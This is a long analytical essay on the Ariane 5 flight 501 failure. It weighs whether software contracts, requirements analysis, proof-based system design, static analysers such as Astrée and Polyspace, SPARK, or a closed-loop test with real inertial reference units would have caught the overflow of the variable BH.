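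The last obstacle is the most serious and affects an analyser as much as a person. Without Ariane 5's trajectory, the supplier's reviewers couldn't calculate how large BH would get. A reviewer at the prime contractor could have obtained the trajectory. But the prime contractor had helped decide to leave it out of the SRI's specification, and Garlington suggests that the reviewer might even have been the person who left it out.

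The best defence of contracts is that a written condition exposes missing data, because a reviewer who must confirm that BH stays below a limit has to ask for the trajectory if it is missing. David Allen, who favoured contracts, argued in 2000 that a team trained in them would have been less likely to agree to leave BH unprotected. Garlington replied that the people who decided what went into the SRI's specification were quite likely unaware of the software team's methods. The engineers had also already asked the right question about BH and accepted the answer that there was a large margin. A contract would have kept reminding reviewers of the question, but a reviewer would still have had to distrust an answer that several companies had accepted.

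### Checks in tests and in flight

Running the contracts as checks would have added little. The supplier had Ariane 4's trajectory, which would have satisfied the condition, and the prime contractor's simulations left out the real SRIs. If either company had run Ariane 5's trajectory through a real SRI, it would have noticed the fault without a contract. As Garlington says, the fault occurred in normal operation on a normal flight, and a complete shutdown would be hard to miss.

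He also warns against testing with the checks on and flying with them off. The extra code changes the program's timing, which can hide faults that depend on the order of events. He had also documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with checks on and incorrect code with checks off. Nick Leaton, who defended contracts, answered that people who don't trust their compiler should not use it for safety-critical software. This dispute has little bearing on flight 501, because the tests would have missed the fault with or without the checks.

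Jézéquel and Meyer gave up the in-flight check because it would use processor time. Garlington has a better reason, which is that they never say in their column what the program should do when a condition fails. They blame the shutdown on a missing exception handler, but according to the board, the specification required the SRI to stop its processor on any exception. A failed precondition also raises an exception, so unless someone had changed that rule, both SRIs would have stopped just as they did.

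### What the authors gave up

Jézéquel answered on an IRISA web page that collected comments on the column. He said the column had only tried, in less than two pages, to interest readers in contracts for reused components. Strictly speaking, he wrote, contracts are "neither sufficient", because they need a proper engineering process around them, "nor necessary", because a team of geniuses could program the whole system in binary. He did consider it necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Garlington replied that Jézéquel seemed to agree with his critique, which was aimed at the column and not at Jézéquel's personal position.

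The IRISA page also includes comments from engineers who agreed with the column's advice but thought its claim was too strong. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, wrote that almost any extra care in this area would have prevented the crash, and that crediting one language was unconvincing. Wes Groleau, of Hughes Defense Communications, would have accepted "might" in place of "probably". Robert White, who worked on embedded systems, said that aerospace companies had written requirements and tested against them long before Eiffel, and that the crash happened because the project did not fully follow this practice.

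Meyer conceded less. In August 1997 he said it would be "silly" to claim that only contracts could have found the flaw, and that the column had not claimed this. But Garlington quotes him as calling contracts "a necessary condition to avoid more Ariane-like failures" in the same debate. Garlington therefore had some reason to argue that contracts were not necessary, as well as that they were not sufficient.

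Three years later, Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, made a better case. He said that anyone can name a measure that would have prevented an accident once the error is known. But Eiffel programmers already check calls against contracts routinely and with little effort, he said, so nobody has to invent the practice with Ariane in mind. He also thought the important question is how a serious but imperfect process would perform, since a perfect one would catch the error whatever method it used.

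This is a good standard for any prevention claim, and it rules out measures that make sense only in hindsight. But it makes the case for contracts depend on an empirical question, which is how reliably teams with this habit find mismatches in large projects with many companies. Garlington had already objected that the column offered no controlled study and no case of Eiffel in a comparable system. The column's supporters mostly offered personal experience. Ted Velkoff, for instance, had added contracts by hand to about 8,000 lines of Ada and C++ and found the method useful but tedious. He guessed that only a fifth of programmers would keep it up without a language like Eiffel, but called this pure conjecture.

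### A contract for the whole unit

In the 2000 thread, David Gillon pointed out that the project had reused the SRI as a complete piece of equipment. People outside the SRI's development mistakenly assumed that its old requirements still applied. Contracts would therefore have made a difference only if the whole Ariane 5 programme had used them. Meyer answered that the method works for components from any source. If a component has no contract, its new users examine it and write one, and they don't use it until they know its conditions of use.

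Gillon's objection exposes a gap in Jézéquel and Meyer's column, which says that Ariane 5's calling software failed to meet the expectations of Ariane 4's routines. But the alignment software that calculated BH was inside the SRI and came from Ariane 4 along with the conversion. A team that compared the calls with those on Ariane 4 would have seen no change in the code, because only the rocket's motion, and therefore the values, had changed.

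To find the mismatch, someone had to translate the condition on BH into a condition on the horizontal velocity that drives it, then state that as a limit on the whole SRI. Durchholz sketched how this might look in Eiffel. One module describes the rocket and specifies a maximum speed that it never exceeds. Another describes the SRI and guarantees its output only up to its own maximum speed. An engineer who compares the two can see that Ariane 5's maximum is higher. Durchholz added that this didn't mean contracts would have caught the problem.

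Howard Ludwig found a flaw in the sketch, which is that it ignores time. Any launcher will exceed such a speed limit at some point in its flight, and on Ariane 4 this did no harm because alignment had stopped by then. A plain limit would have been false for Ariane 4 too, and its engineers would soon have learned to disregard it. The limit has to apply only while alignment is running:

for 50 seconds after flight mode begins, horizontal velocity stays below the value at which BH would overflow.

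Even this is simplified, because BH may depend on more than the velocity at a given moment. But the project lacked a contract of this kind on the SRI, rather than on one routine. Such a contract would have recorded W, the assumption about the world, where the new rocket's engineers would see it. The board's call for a statement of the SRI's operating limits is the strongest support for Jézéquel and Meyer's basic idea, although the board wanted the limits in the system specification and didn't ask for a new programming language. Ludwig doubted that people would have written such a condition in advance, since they thought the software had no purpose after lift-off and so could do no harm.

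### Ladkin's verdict

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, reviewed the dispute in March 1998 and called Jézéquel and Meyer's argument "fundamentally mistaken" (Ladkin 1998). He argued that a system consists of requirements, design and hardware. Everyone agreed that the hardware was not at fault, and Jézéquel and Meyer had themselves ruled out design and implementation, so in his view they should have concluded that the error was in the requirements. Instead they proposed changing the design by annotating individual modules. The programmers had met Ariane 4's requirements, but nobody had carried the limit on BH over into the requirements for Ariane 5. For Ladkin, the natural remedy is therefore a better requirements process, with tests of the integrated system.

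Part of this disagreement is about labels. A "reuse specification error" is a missing statement of what a module needs from its surroundings, which can reasonably be called a missing requirement. The practical difference is whether that statement belongs in the module's code or in the requirements for the whole rocket. Gillon's point about the reuse of the complete unit supports Ladkin, as does an account from Colin O'Halloran, a member of the inquiry board, reported in *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005). The alignment function that failed began as assembler code for an SRI with mechanical gyros. Engineers rewrote it in Ada for laser gyros and kept a process that made little sense for the new hardware. O'Halloran described this as a subtle "re-use" of old requirements. A precondition specifies when a routine is safe to call, so it would not have shown whether the alignment function was still needed.

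In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) prefers to call the accident a failure of risk management. The decision to leave the variable BH unprotected was right when the engineers made it but became wrong when the rocket changed, and nobody reviewed it. He grants that more precise specifications could have helped reveal the risk.

Ladkin agrees with most of Garlington's critique but still thinks the language was partly to blame, because Ada let the SRI's programmers leave the conversion of BH unprotected without writing anything. He would use a language that makes programmers state what happens whenever an operation can raise an exception. To leave BH unprotected, they would have had to write "No Handler". Examiners of the safety case, the documented argument that a safety-critical system is safe enough to use, could then look at every place where those words appeared.

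This proposal avoids several of the problems with the precondition. Nobody has to choose the right bound, work out the scaling or remember to write the condition, because the compiler rejects code that leaves the matter open. The marks would also be easy to collect, and only three of the seven variables would have had one. The resulting list would resemble an analyser's warnings, but without any attempt to show which are harmless.

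A programmer could satisfy the rule with a handler that stops the processor, which is what the specification demanded. Ladkin admits that inspectors might skim over a mark "on their way to the coffee break". Careful inspectors would have found the old reasoning about BH, but they would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to see that it no longer held.

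## The case that the fault lay in the requirements

Because the requirements left out the trajectory, some critics conclude that formal verification would not have prevented the accident. The SRI did what its specification said, including shutting down, so a proof that it met the specification would have succeeded, and Ariane 501 would still have broken up.

Gérard Le Lann, who worked on real-time and fault-tolerant computing at INRIA, made this argument five months after the inquiry board reported. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), he accepts the Board's account of the events but not its conclusion that the SRI's software contained specification and design errors. He places the faults earlier, in how the project captured the requirements of the rocket and its environment, and in how it designed and dimensioned the on-board computing system. Dimensioning means fixing the quantities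 in a design, such as the number of processors or of bits that hold a value.

### Who decides how large BH can be

Le Lann separates variables that only one program uses, such as a loop counter, from variables that depend on the outside world. A programmer can decide the range of the first kind. BH is the second kind. It depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, so its range has to be worked out from the physics of the flight, and he thinks that job belongs to the engineers responsible for the whole system. He thinks the choice of 16 bits for BH was no more a software design error than the choice of a slow processor would be.

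Le Lann supports this with a thought experiment. If engineers had built the conversion into a chip to make it faster, with the same 16 bits for the result, the flight would have failed in the same way and the Board would have reported a hardware design error. He considers both the software and hardware labels meaningless, because the conversion procedure was right and only the space for its result was too small.

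He also faults the project for never specifying when alignment should run. An Ariane 5 engineer would have known that it had no use after lift-off, but the people who scheduled the SRI's tasks could not have guessed this.

Le Lann's remaining complaint is about redundancy. Engineers assumed that at most one SRI would fail and that a failed unit would go silent. On flight 501 both failed, and the active one kept sending data. If a faulty unit can send wrong values, the on-board computer has to follow the majority, so tolerating f faulty units takes more than 2f units, or three units to tolerate one fault. He admits that extra units would not have saved flight 501, since identical units share the same fault. A project therefore has to prove that its requirements and design are free of such faults, or install units of different design.

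Le Lann makes two slips, neither of which affects his argument about who should have worked out BH's range. He writes that the on-board computer receives BH and uses it to steer, whereas the Board describes BH as an internal measure of alignment. He also suggests that a check in the on-board computer would have made up for the missing check in the SRI. The computer could have rejected the diagnostic data, but with both SRIs down it would have had nothing else to steer by.

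Le Lann goes further in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, written after Ariane 5's third flight. He argues that the accident had a single cause, the failure to specify that alignment should stop at lift-off. Nobody intended to build a launcher with Ariane 5's technology that needed alignment in flight. Le Lann calls this imaginary rocket Ariane 4.5 and says that its only flight was 501. Flights 502 and 503 flew successfully with alignment off after lift-off, so correcting the alignment code had no practical value.

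He calls this the only cause because no other factor in the Board's report comes before it in the causal chain. Even if he is right, a later check can still catch an early mistake. Ladkin, who also classed the accident as a requirements error, pointed out that an accident usually has many necessary factors and that removing any one of them would prevent it. Identifying where the fault began therefore doesn't show which methods would have prevented the accident. Switching alignment off would also have left in place the rule that one software exception halts both units.

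### Proof for the whole system

Le Lann proposes a proof-based method for designing whole computing systems. He objects to verifying the software alone because that starts too late.

The method has three stages. In the first, engineers turn the client's description of the application and its environment into a precise problem, listing every outside event, every task and every variable that depends on the world, but leaving the numbers open. In the second, they design a solution and prove at each step that it solves the problem whatever the numbers are. Le Lann compares this to proving a theorem for every value of x. In the third, the client supplies the numbers for a particular case, and the engineers calculate the sizes the design needs.

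For BH, the last stage would be simple. A signed integer of b bits holds values up to 2^(b−1) − 1, so the engineers need the smallest b for which

2^(b−1) − 1 ≥ the largest BH on any planned flight.

For example, a maximum of 30,000 would need 16 bits, and a maximum of 40,000 would need 17. The engineers cannot calculate b until they know the largest BH for Ariane 5, and under the method nobody may start on the software until every such size is known.

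This is a stronger safeguard than a contract in the code, because a reviewer can read a condition on BH and accept an old reason for believing it, while a missing number is harder to overlook. The method also allows engineers to reuse an old design only if the problem it solved was at least as demanding as the new one, and they must then work out the sizes again.

Ladkin similarly says that rigorous verification up to the top-level requirements, together with rigorous analysis of those requirements, would have caught the error. Both men want the proof to reach R, the requirement on the whole rocket, instead of stopping at S, the SRI's specification.

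Le Lann writes that his method would "for sure" have saved the flight, and adds in the same sentence that this is easier to say now. His research group had developed the method and applied it to studies of modular avionics, aircraft landing systems and nuclear safety systems, so he had a stake in the answer, as Cousot and Meyer did in theirs. He does not compare these studies with projects that worked in another way. He also says that nobody can blame Ariane's system engineers for not using a proof-based method, because such methods had only recently emerged. The claim for static analysis has the same problem of timing.

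The project partners would also have had to accept a method that ruled out their own decision about the trajectory. Even then, the result would have depended on whether the number they supplied was right.

### Components that work as specified

Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, reached a similar diagnosis. Her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares Ariane 501 with the loss of two Mars spacecraft, a Titan launch that left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit, and the four-month loss of contact with the solar observatory SOHO in 1998. In most of these cases the hardware and software behaved as specified, and the damage came from how the parts worked together. The Titan launch is a partial exception because it failed due to a typing error in a data file.

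Leveson separates reliability from safety because software can reliably do the wrong thing, and whether its behaviour is safe depends on the system around it. She concludes that safe use in one environment gives no information about safety in another. This conclusion is a little strong for the SRI, much of which did the same job on both rockets, but it is accurate for the alignment function.

She groups the common factors under three headings:

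- **Safety culture.** Engineers and managers were complacent about software. The Ariane programme assumed that software was correct until somebody showed it to be faulty.
- **Management and organisation.** Responsibility was spread among partners with gaps between them, and information did not reach the people who needed it.
- **Technical work.** Specifications were poor or missing, projects kept functions they didn't need, and they reused software without a new safety analysis. Reviews, hazard analysis, test environments and the design of operators' displays were also weak.

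She goes back further than the Board and asks whether the alignment function should ever have run after lift-off, since it was convenient but not essential even on Ariane 4.

She acknowledges that her evidence on the organisation behind Ariane is thin. The Board's report contains almost nothing on it, apart from a recommendation that the partners have clearer authority and responsibility. She also studied only accidents, so her comparison cannot show how often the same weaknesses occur on successful missions.

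Le Lann would accept units of different design where no proof exists, but Leveson's evidence makes this remedy look less secure. She cites experiments, including one of her own with John Knight, in which programs written by separate teams did not fail independently and tended to go wrong on the same unusual or difficult inputs. In a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in flight testing came from the part that managed the redundancy. A second SRI from another supplier might have survived flight 501 by luck, if its designers had given BH more bits.

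Leveson proposes analysing hazards for the whole system before anyone writes software, and stating what the software must never do. For Ariane, one such statement would be that the two SRIs must never stop together in flight. She sees great potential in formal specification languages, but thinks most of them take too much training for the engineers from other fields who need to review them.

### How often the requirements are at fault

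Leveson supports her emphasis on specifications with Lutz (1993), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, which examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. Robyn Lutz classed 209 of them as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. She traced each from the program fault to the human mistake behind it, and then to the process weakness that made the mistake likely.

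A blog summary of the study, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), reports that about half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions that were present but did the wrong thing. The others were missing operations (often checks on whether the data entering a module was reasonable), wrong values in conditions or limits, and faulty interfaces. Of the faults in conditions or limits, 73% were safety-related.

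The interface faults came overwhelmingly from miscommunication between teams, often between software developers and system engineers. The other faults came mainly from mistakes in recognising the requirements, and nearly half of the safety-related mistakes of this kind involved a missing requirement.

Three years before Ariane 501, Lutz gave advice that closely fits the accident. She recommended formal specifications alongside those in ordinary language, protection against overflow, and models that predict the range of possible values rather than allowable ones. The Ariane 5 project knew the allowable range for BH but apparently never worked out which values were possible.

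Lutz's study may also be the source of an exaggerated claim. Ladkin wrote that over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems are requirements errors, "according to a JPL study that has become folklore". He may have meant Lutz's study, since JPL, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran both Voyager and Galileo. If so, it does not support his claim. Its summary contains no such figure, and Lutz counted errors found in testing on the two spacecraft, not failures in use. The "nearly half" figure is also a share of only one group of errors. Leveson says that almost all software-related aerospace accidents involve flawed requirements, but gives no count. She also quotes an estimate that 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions happen early in a project, but that is a share of decisions, not accidents.

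Other counts support the same conclusion, though with shares below 90%. In an article published by NASA (2013), a team traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, examined 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. In 40%, the software lacked code that would have averted the problem, a category that includes missing requirements. Only 18% were programming errors in the traditional sense.

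Lorraine Prokop, a software specialist at NASA, classifies Ariane 501 as a programming error rather than a case of missing code. This seems to count against Le Lann, but her classification deliberately sets root causes aside. She counts code as missing if adding it would have averted the problem, and by that test the unprotected conversion of BH should probably have counted. Requirements clearly account for a large share of serious software faults, but how large depends on how such cases are classified.

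### The specification that every program shares

The alignment function had no purpose on Ariane 5, so the project wrote no requirement or test for it. In the teaching slides *Software Engineering Case Studies*, Sommerville (2004) concludes that there was "no possibility of discovering the problem".

Supporters of static analysis can answer that Airbus relied on an implicit specification, that a program commits no run-time error. An analyser can check this without using the written requirements, so a missing or mistaken requirement cannot cause it to miss an overflow. Sommerville's conclusion is therefore too strong. So is Le Lann's claim that the flight would have failed even if every module had been proven correct, unless "correct" means only that each module met its written specification.

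Le Lann later conceded part of this. He listed four questions that a good software method might, "maybe, with luck", have led someone to ask:

1. When should this function be available, and when not?
2. What is the range of possible values for horizontal velocity?
3. In what ways do we assume that a processor can fail?
4. Could a common fault bring down both SRIs?

He thought the last two were much less likely to come up. If a sound analyser is run with no stated input range, the second question no longer depends on luck to come up, because whoever examines the warning about BH has to ask how fast the rocket will fly. The analyser does not prompt the other three questions, and if analysts enter the old rocket's range, it does not prompt the second either.

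"No run-time error" was also stricter than the SRI's specification, which accepted an exception as long as the unit then shut down. A general requirements checklist would not have led reviewers to the stricter requirement. The first question in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, is whether the specification gives a response to out-of-range values for every input. BH was not an input, and even if the reviewers had extended the question to internal values, they could have answered yes, because a shutdown is a response.

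A program can also be free of run-time errors and still be wrong. A programmer could have silenced the warning by capping BH at 32,767. That would have saved flight 501, because nothing in flight depended on the alignment results. The same cap on a velocity that the rocket steers by would feed it false data without any warning. The on-board computer likewise misread a diagnostic pattern without a run-time error, because it could process the bits as ordinary numbers. In Prokop's collection, software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and stopped in the rest. Some of the wrong output began with a run-time error, as on Ariane, but an analyser that checks only for such errors would miss much of it.

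Le Lann asked whether the rest of flight 501's software contained errors that would have destroyed flight 502. He received one informative answer, from experts who favoured inspecting the code. They had searched it after the accident and found errors, but no fatal ones.

### A test with the real SRI

The main alternative to verification is the closed-loop test with real SRIs that the project dropped in 1992, and it needs the same scrutiny. Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to find a test that would have revealed the fault, but usually difficult to show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand.

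Her warning has less force here than usual. The test case was the planned flight, which is the first one any team would run, and nobody would have needed to know that BH existed. The simulation would have produced the accelerations of an Ariane 5 launch, and both SRI units would have calculated BH from them and stopped. For a contract or a proof, somebody has to turn the trajectory into a limit on BH, but in the simulation the equipment does the calculation. The result would also have been hard to dismiss, because the simulated rocket would have gone out of control.

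Le Lann objects that testing can never give enough confidence. He estimates that demonstrating the reliability a client such as ESA asks for would take dozens of years of tests, and he argues that a simulation is only as good as the evidence that it resembles reality. He adds that tests require the same knowledge as a proof but produce results only after the system exists.

The first of these objections is right for rare faults. If a fault appears in a fraction q of flights, and the simulated flights vary as real ones do, the chance that n simulations all miss it is

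(1 − q)^n.

If a fault appears in one flight in a thousand, 1,000 simulations have a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. The overflow of BH, by contrast, would have occurred on any normal Ariane 5 flight with this software, so q was practically 1 and a single simulation would have been enough to reveal it. The project worried about the precision of its test electronics, but small errors would hardly have hidden a value so much higher than on Ariane 4.

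Le Lann's belief that proof would, at least in theory, make integration testing unnecessary looks risky because his proofs start from numbers that people supply. A test with real equipment can reveal that one of those numbers is wrong, provided the simulated flight doesn't repeat the mistake. Prokop recommends combining such tests with tests of abnormal situations, because checking code against its requirements cannot reveal what the requirements leave out.

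Leveson suggests that, even without the new trajectory, engineers might have found the error in how the SRI handled exceptions by testing it with inputs outside its specification. An analyser does something similar when nobody restricts the inputs, but it covers all of them.

For flight 501, the closed-loop test is still the more convincing remedy, because it would have supplied the right environment and a result that people would have believed. But the project might not have run it, since the engineers had already considered and rejected it.

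## What an analyser would have reported, and who would have believed it

A closed-loop test would have run Ariane 5's planned flight as a matter of course. A static analyser covers the flights its users describe, or every flight if they describe none, so its report on the SRI would have depended on what they described. The line of code that failed is public, so we can work out the report for each case.

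### One conversion, three flights

Miné reproduces the faulty Ada statement in his lecture slides. Its names are abbreviated French, so any reading of it is partly inference, but it seems to do three things at once:

```
scaled := BH / smallest_step
short  := scaled, converted to a signed 16-bit integer
result := the same 16 bits, relabelled as unsigned
```

The Ada name of the constant called `smallest_step` here contains "LSB", which usually means "least significant bit". The first step therefore probably expresses BH as a multiple of the smallest amount the integer can record. The program failed at the second step. Garlington was right to suspect that the SRI scaled BH before converting it.

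Let x be the scaled value. The conversion is safe if x lies between −32,768 and 32,767.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's public report gives no values of BH, so these numbers are only illustrative. The SRIs failed about 30 seconds after lift-off, and alignment would have continued until about 40 seconds. Suppose x is zero at lift-off and proportional to horizontal velocity, which increases at a constant rate. If x reached 32,767 at 30 seconds, it would have reached about 43,700 (32,767 × 40/30) at 40 seconds. Ariane 4 gained horizontal velocity at a fifth of the rate, so its x would have peaked at about 8,740.

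| What the analyst enters | Range of x | Verdict on the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | unlimited | may overflow |
| Ariane 4's trajectory | 0 to 8,740 | proved safe |
| Ariane 5's trajectory | 0 to 43,700 | may overflow |

If the analyser were given no range for horizontal velocity, it would probably raise two alarms on this line. The data type limits each accelerometer reading, but horizontal velocity is a running sum of the readings, and widening pushes the bound on a running sum to infinity. The first alarm would be for a possible multiplication result too large for the floating-point format (above about 10^308 for 64 bits), which could not happen on any real flight. The second would be for a result that may not fit in 16 bits, which is the error that destroyed the rocket.

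The proof that assumes Ariane 4's trajectory is valid, and its conclusion was true on Ariane 4, but it doesn't cover a rocket that gains velocity five times faster. At that ratio, any Ariane 4 peak above about 6,553 (32,767 / 5), which is only a fifth of the available range, leads to an overflow on Ariane 5. At the illustrative peak of 8,740, the limit is still almost four times the highest value on Ariane 4, which a reviewer could reasonably call a large margin of safety.

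With Ariane 5's trajectory as input, the alarm reflects an overflow that will happen, but the analyser may not present it as more serious than the others. MathWorks' *Polyspace Products for Ada* lists the colours of Polyspace's verdicts, including red for an operation that fails every time it runs and orange for one that the tool can't settle. The conversion of BH worked for the first 30 seconds of the flight, so it would probably have been orange, the same colour as a false alarm.

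In Miné's summary, a "yes" from an analyser means the program is definitely safe, and a "no" means "I don't know". Engineers who saw the conversion of BH marked orange would have learned only that the tool couldn't rule out an overflow, not that one would happen 30 seconds after lift-off.

The second and third cases also assume that the analyser works out the range of x exactly, which is unlikely. A trajectory gives accelerations, and if the analyst enters only the highest one, the analyser has to allow for a flight that holds it for all 40 seconds. If Ariane 4's peak horizontal acceleration was four times its average and x still ended at 8,740, the calculated upper bound would be 4 × 8,740 = 34,960, and the analyser would raise a false alarm. Entering a separate range for each second of flight would remove the alarm, but somebody would have to prepare those ranges.

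### Protected variables raise alarms too

The four variables that the engineers protected would have stayed on the list. *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020), an article on the French site LinuxFr, transcribes a scan of the neighbouring code for BV, the vertical counterpart of BH. That code first converts the scaled value to a 32-bit integer. If the result is above 32,767, the program stores the highest 16-bit value. If it is below −32,768, the program stores the lowest. Otherwise it converts the result to 16 bits.

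Interval analysis can show that the last step, the conversion to 16 bits, is safe on any flight, because the two tests leave only values between −32,768 and 32,767. The first conversion produces a 32-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 2,147,483,647. Without an input range, the analyser can't rule out a larger value, so it raises an alarm there. On any real rocket this alarm is almost certainly false.

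Without a description of the flight, the analysis would therefore have flagged protected and unprotected variables alike. An engineer could have told them apart by their limits, since a value that overflows only above two billion is less worrying than one that overflows above 32,767. But this would have produced roughly the list of unprotected variables that the project already had.

### The ATV's false alarms

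How seriously engineers take one orange conversion depends partly on how many others there are. The best evidence comes from the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a European cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station. One of its computers, the Monitoring and Safing Unit, ran safety software with navigation and control algorithms. Astrium, the company that by then built Ariane 5, planned to use static analysis while developing this software. According to *Space Software Validation using Abstract Interpretation*, Astrium dropped the plan because the tool raised too many false alarms on floating-point operations.

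Astrium still ran Polyspace, the commercial successor to IABC, on all its critical software, but the tool could not handle floating-point calculations and iterative algorithms. The SRI's alignment function was also of this kind, since the Board describes it as "complex mathematical filter functions". If a company that had experienced flight 501 could drop the analysis from a safety program, a project in the early 1990s, with only a research prototype and before any such accident, could have done so more easily.

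To limit the false alarms, Astrium also had to switch off Polyspace's check for floating-point overflow. This weakens the prevention claim less than it seems to, because in the statement for BH it would have silenced the alarm about the multiplication but left the alarm about the conversion to 16 bits, which is a separate check. However, when an analyser can't bound a floating-point result, it also can't prove that any conversion using that result is safe. Even with the overflow check off, those conversions stay orange, whether they are dangerous or not.

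Polyspace left several hundred false alarms in the ATV case study. If there were 300 and an engineer needed an hour for each, checking them would take less than eight weeks. That would have cost little compared with the loss of flight 501, which Miné puts at more than $370 million, so expense alone would not have been a good reason to skip the analysis. But an engineer can settle an alarm in an hour only with the necessary facts at hand, and for BH the necessary fact was the trajectory.

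### What it took to reach zero

Souyris and Delmas, two Airbus engineers, argue that even a small number of false alarms must be reduced to zero, for both safety and industrial reasons. The ESA study tested whether newer tools could achieve this on space software. The team ran Astrée on a version of the ATV safety software supplied by Astrium.

Astrée found real bugs: wrong array accesses, wrong uses of memory copies, and incorrect numerical protections. The incorrect protections show that adding a protection, as the SRI's engineers did for four variables, doesn't guarantee that it works.

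The team then went through several steps to remove the remaining alarms:

1. It wrote a library of mathematical functions that Astrée could analyse, and looked for the settings of the code generator that gave the most precise results.
2. It defined the program's environment, including the acceptable values of each input and the maximum running time. Every project has to do this for itself.
3. It added as few numerical protections as it could.
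4. It supplied "known facts", statements about the program that Astrée takes as true. These came from analysis by hand or from FLUCTUAT, a tool that studies the accuracy of numerical calculations.

After this, Astrée reported no false alarms. On a laptop, it needed two and a half minutes for 8,000 lines of control code and less than two minutes for 6,000 lines of navigation code. The speed and the fall from several hundred alarms to none are impressive, but the result is a proof under assumptions that people wrote in the second and fourth steps.

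The fourth step matters most for Ariane. Suppose the SRI's engineers had used Astrée and wanted a clean report. Their analysis of the code by hand had convinced them that BH had a large margin of safety, so the natural known fact to supply would have been that x stays below 32,767. Astrée would have accepted it, the alarm would have disappeared, and the report would have shown no possible run-time errors, but the proof would have relied on their mistaken assumption.

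A known fact has one advantage over an argument buried in the project's documents. It is a short, explicit statement next to the code, so a reviewer of the new rocket could find it and ask for the evidence. Jézéquel and Meyer claimed the same benefit for contracts, but in both cases it depends on somebody asking.

Astrée reached zero alarms on Airbus's programs without any known facts because its developers had built in the mathematics that those programs use. Space software is harder to analyse because it has more non-linear calculations, especially with quaternions, groups of four numbers that represent rotations. The developers later added a method for quaternions, which reduced the need for known facts in the ATV software, but filters still needed work. Astrée also couldn't read Ada, the language of both the SRI and the ATV's flight software, so the team analysed C code generated from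 a model. Thirteen years after the accident, the team rated the tools between levels 4 and 5 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, meaning they had been tested in a laboratory or in a relevant environment.

### Where the ranges come from

Cousot, Feret and colleagues describe the first industrial uses of abstract interpretation as open-loop analyses. The analyser has the control program but no model of the vehicle, so it can't work out which inputs the vehicle will produce, and people have to supply the input ranges.

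The ESA study also shows how an analyser can carry such a range through a calculation. One of the ATV's filters smooths acceleration readings. FLUCTUAT showed that for inputs between −10 and 10, the filter's output stays between about −14.07 and 14.07, which matches the limits in Astrium's own documents. In the same way, if somebody had supplied the range of Ariane 5's accelerations, a tool able to follow the SRI's alignment calculation would have produced the range of the internal value BH, which the reviewers lacked.

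After the project, researchers combined FLUCTUAT with a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. This let them describe the spacecraft's physical motion and compare its real position with the position its software estimated, and they found a discrepancy of about 5%. Such a tool comes closer to a closed-loop test because the analyst enters equations of motion instead of a range for each input, but those equations still have to describe the correct rocket.

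Ada offers another way to state ranges. In *Formal Validation of Aerospace Software*, Lesens, Moy and Kanig report an experiment with SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. Developers at Astrium wrote a prototype program for interpreting on-board procedures and gave each variable a range of accepted values. The proof tool, made by AdaCore, where Moy and Kanig worked, then had to prove that no assignment could put a variable outside its range. Applied to BH, this method would require proving not just that the conversion was safe, but that the calculation producing the value stayed in range, then the calculation before that, and so on back to the sensors.

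In the largest part of the prototype, the tool proved 95% of 2,454 checks but only 61% of the 39 range checks. Most of the unproved checks involved constructions that the tool couldn't yet handle or subprograms that were too complex. The code that read external inputs was outside SPARK, in 377 small subprograms for which the developers relied on intensive testing. For a fault like the one in the SRI, the proof would therefore have depended on what the developers assumed or tested about those inputs.

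### What the warning would have added

The engineers had already examined the conversions by hand and put BH among the seven variables at risk. An analysis without input ranges would also have shown that the code alone does not guarantee that BH's value will fit, but they had a reason to believe it would.

An analyser could have helped most by giving the Ariane 5 project a reason to re-examine BH. The project had not done so when it reused the SRI, because the code stayed practically the same. Running an analyser again takes little effort. If the project had run one on every program it adopted, it would have produced a new list of warnings that included BH, and somebody would have had to write down why BH was safe.

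Whoever reviewed the analyser's warning might still have copied the old reason for leaving the BH conversion unprotected. As with a software contract, somebody had to combine the supplier's knowledge of how the SRI calculated BH with the prime contractor's knowledge of the trajectory. Le Lann gave this job to the system engineers, and an analyser's report would have reached them only if the project's rules required it.

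An analyser might also have helped with the limit on processor time that led the engineers to leave three variables unprotected. According to the ESA study, Astrée can often prove a protection unnecessary, and removing it speeds up the program. With reliable ranges, the SRI's engineers might have found that one of their four protected variables didn't need its tests, and they could have used that processor time to protect BH.

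The same feature would have done harm if the engineers had given the analyser Ariane 4's ranges. The analyser would have proved that BH needed no protection, and the engineers could have replaced their argument about a margin with a mathematical proof. A reviewer who doubted the argument could have asked for more evidence, but would have had to notice that the input ranges belonged to another rocket to find fault with the proof.

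Nobody can calculate how likely the engineers were to act, but if a warning had contained no new information about the flight, they would probably have dismissed it for the same reason as before. A warning that x would reach 43,700 on Ariane 5, above the limit of 32,767, would have been very hard to dismiss.

### Two units and one fault

Model checking would have approached the accident from the other side, by asking whether the rocket could lose both SRIs. A very small model is enough to show what it would have found. Each unit is either running or stopped, so the pair has four possible states:

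- both running;
- only the first stopped;
- only the second stopped;
- both stopped.

The flight starts with both running, and the property is that the pair never reaches the state in which both have stopped.

Suppose the modellers allow only random hardware faults, and at most one per flight. From the starting state, either unit may stop, and then nothing more can happen. The search visits three states, never reaches the fourth, and correctly reports that the property holds for this model.

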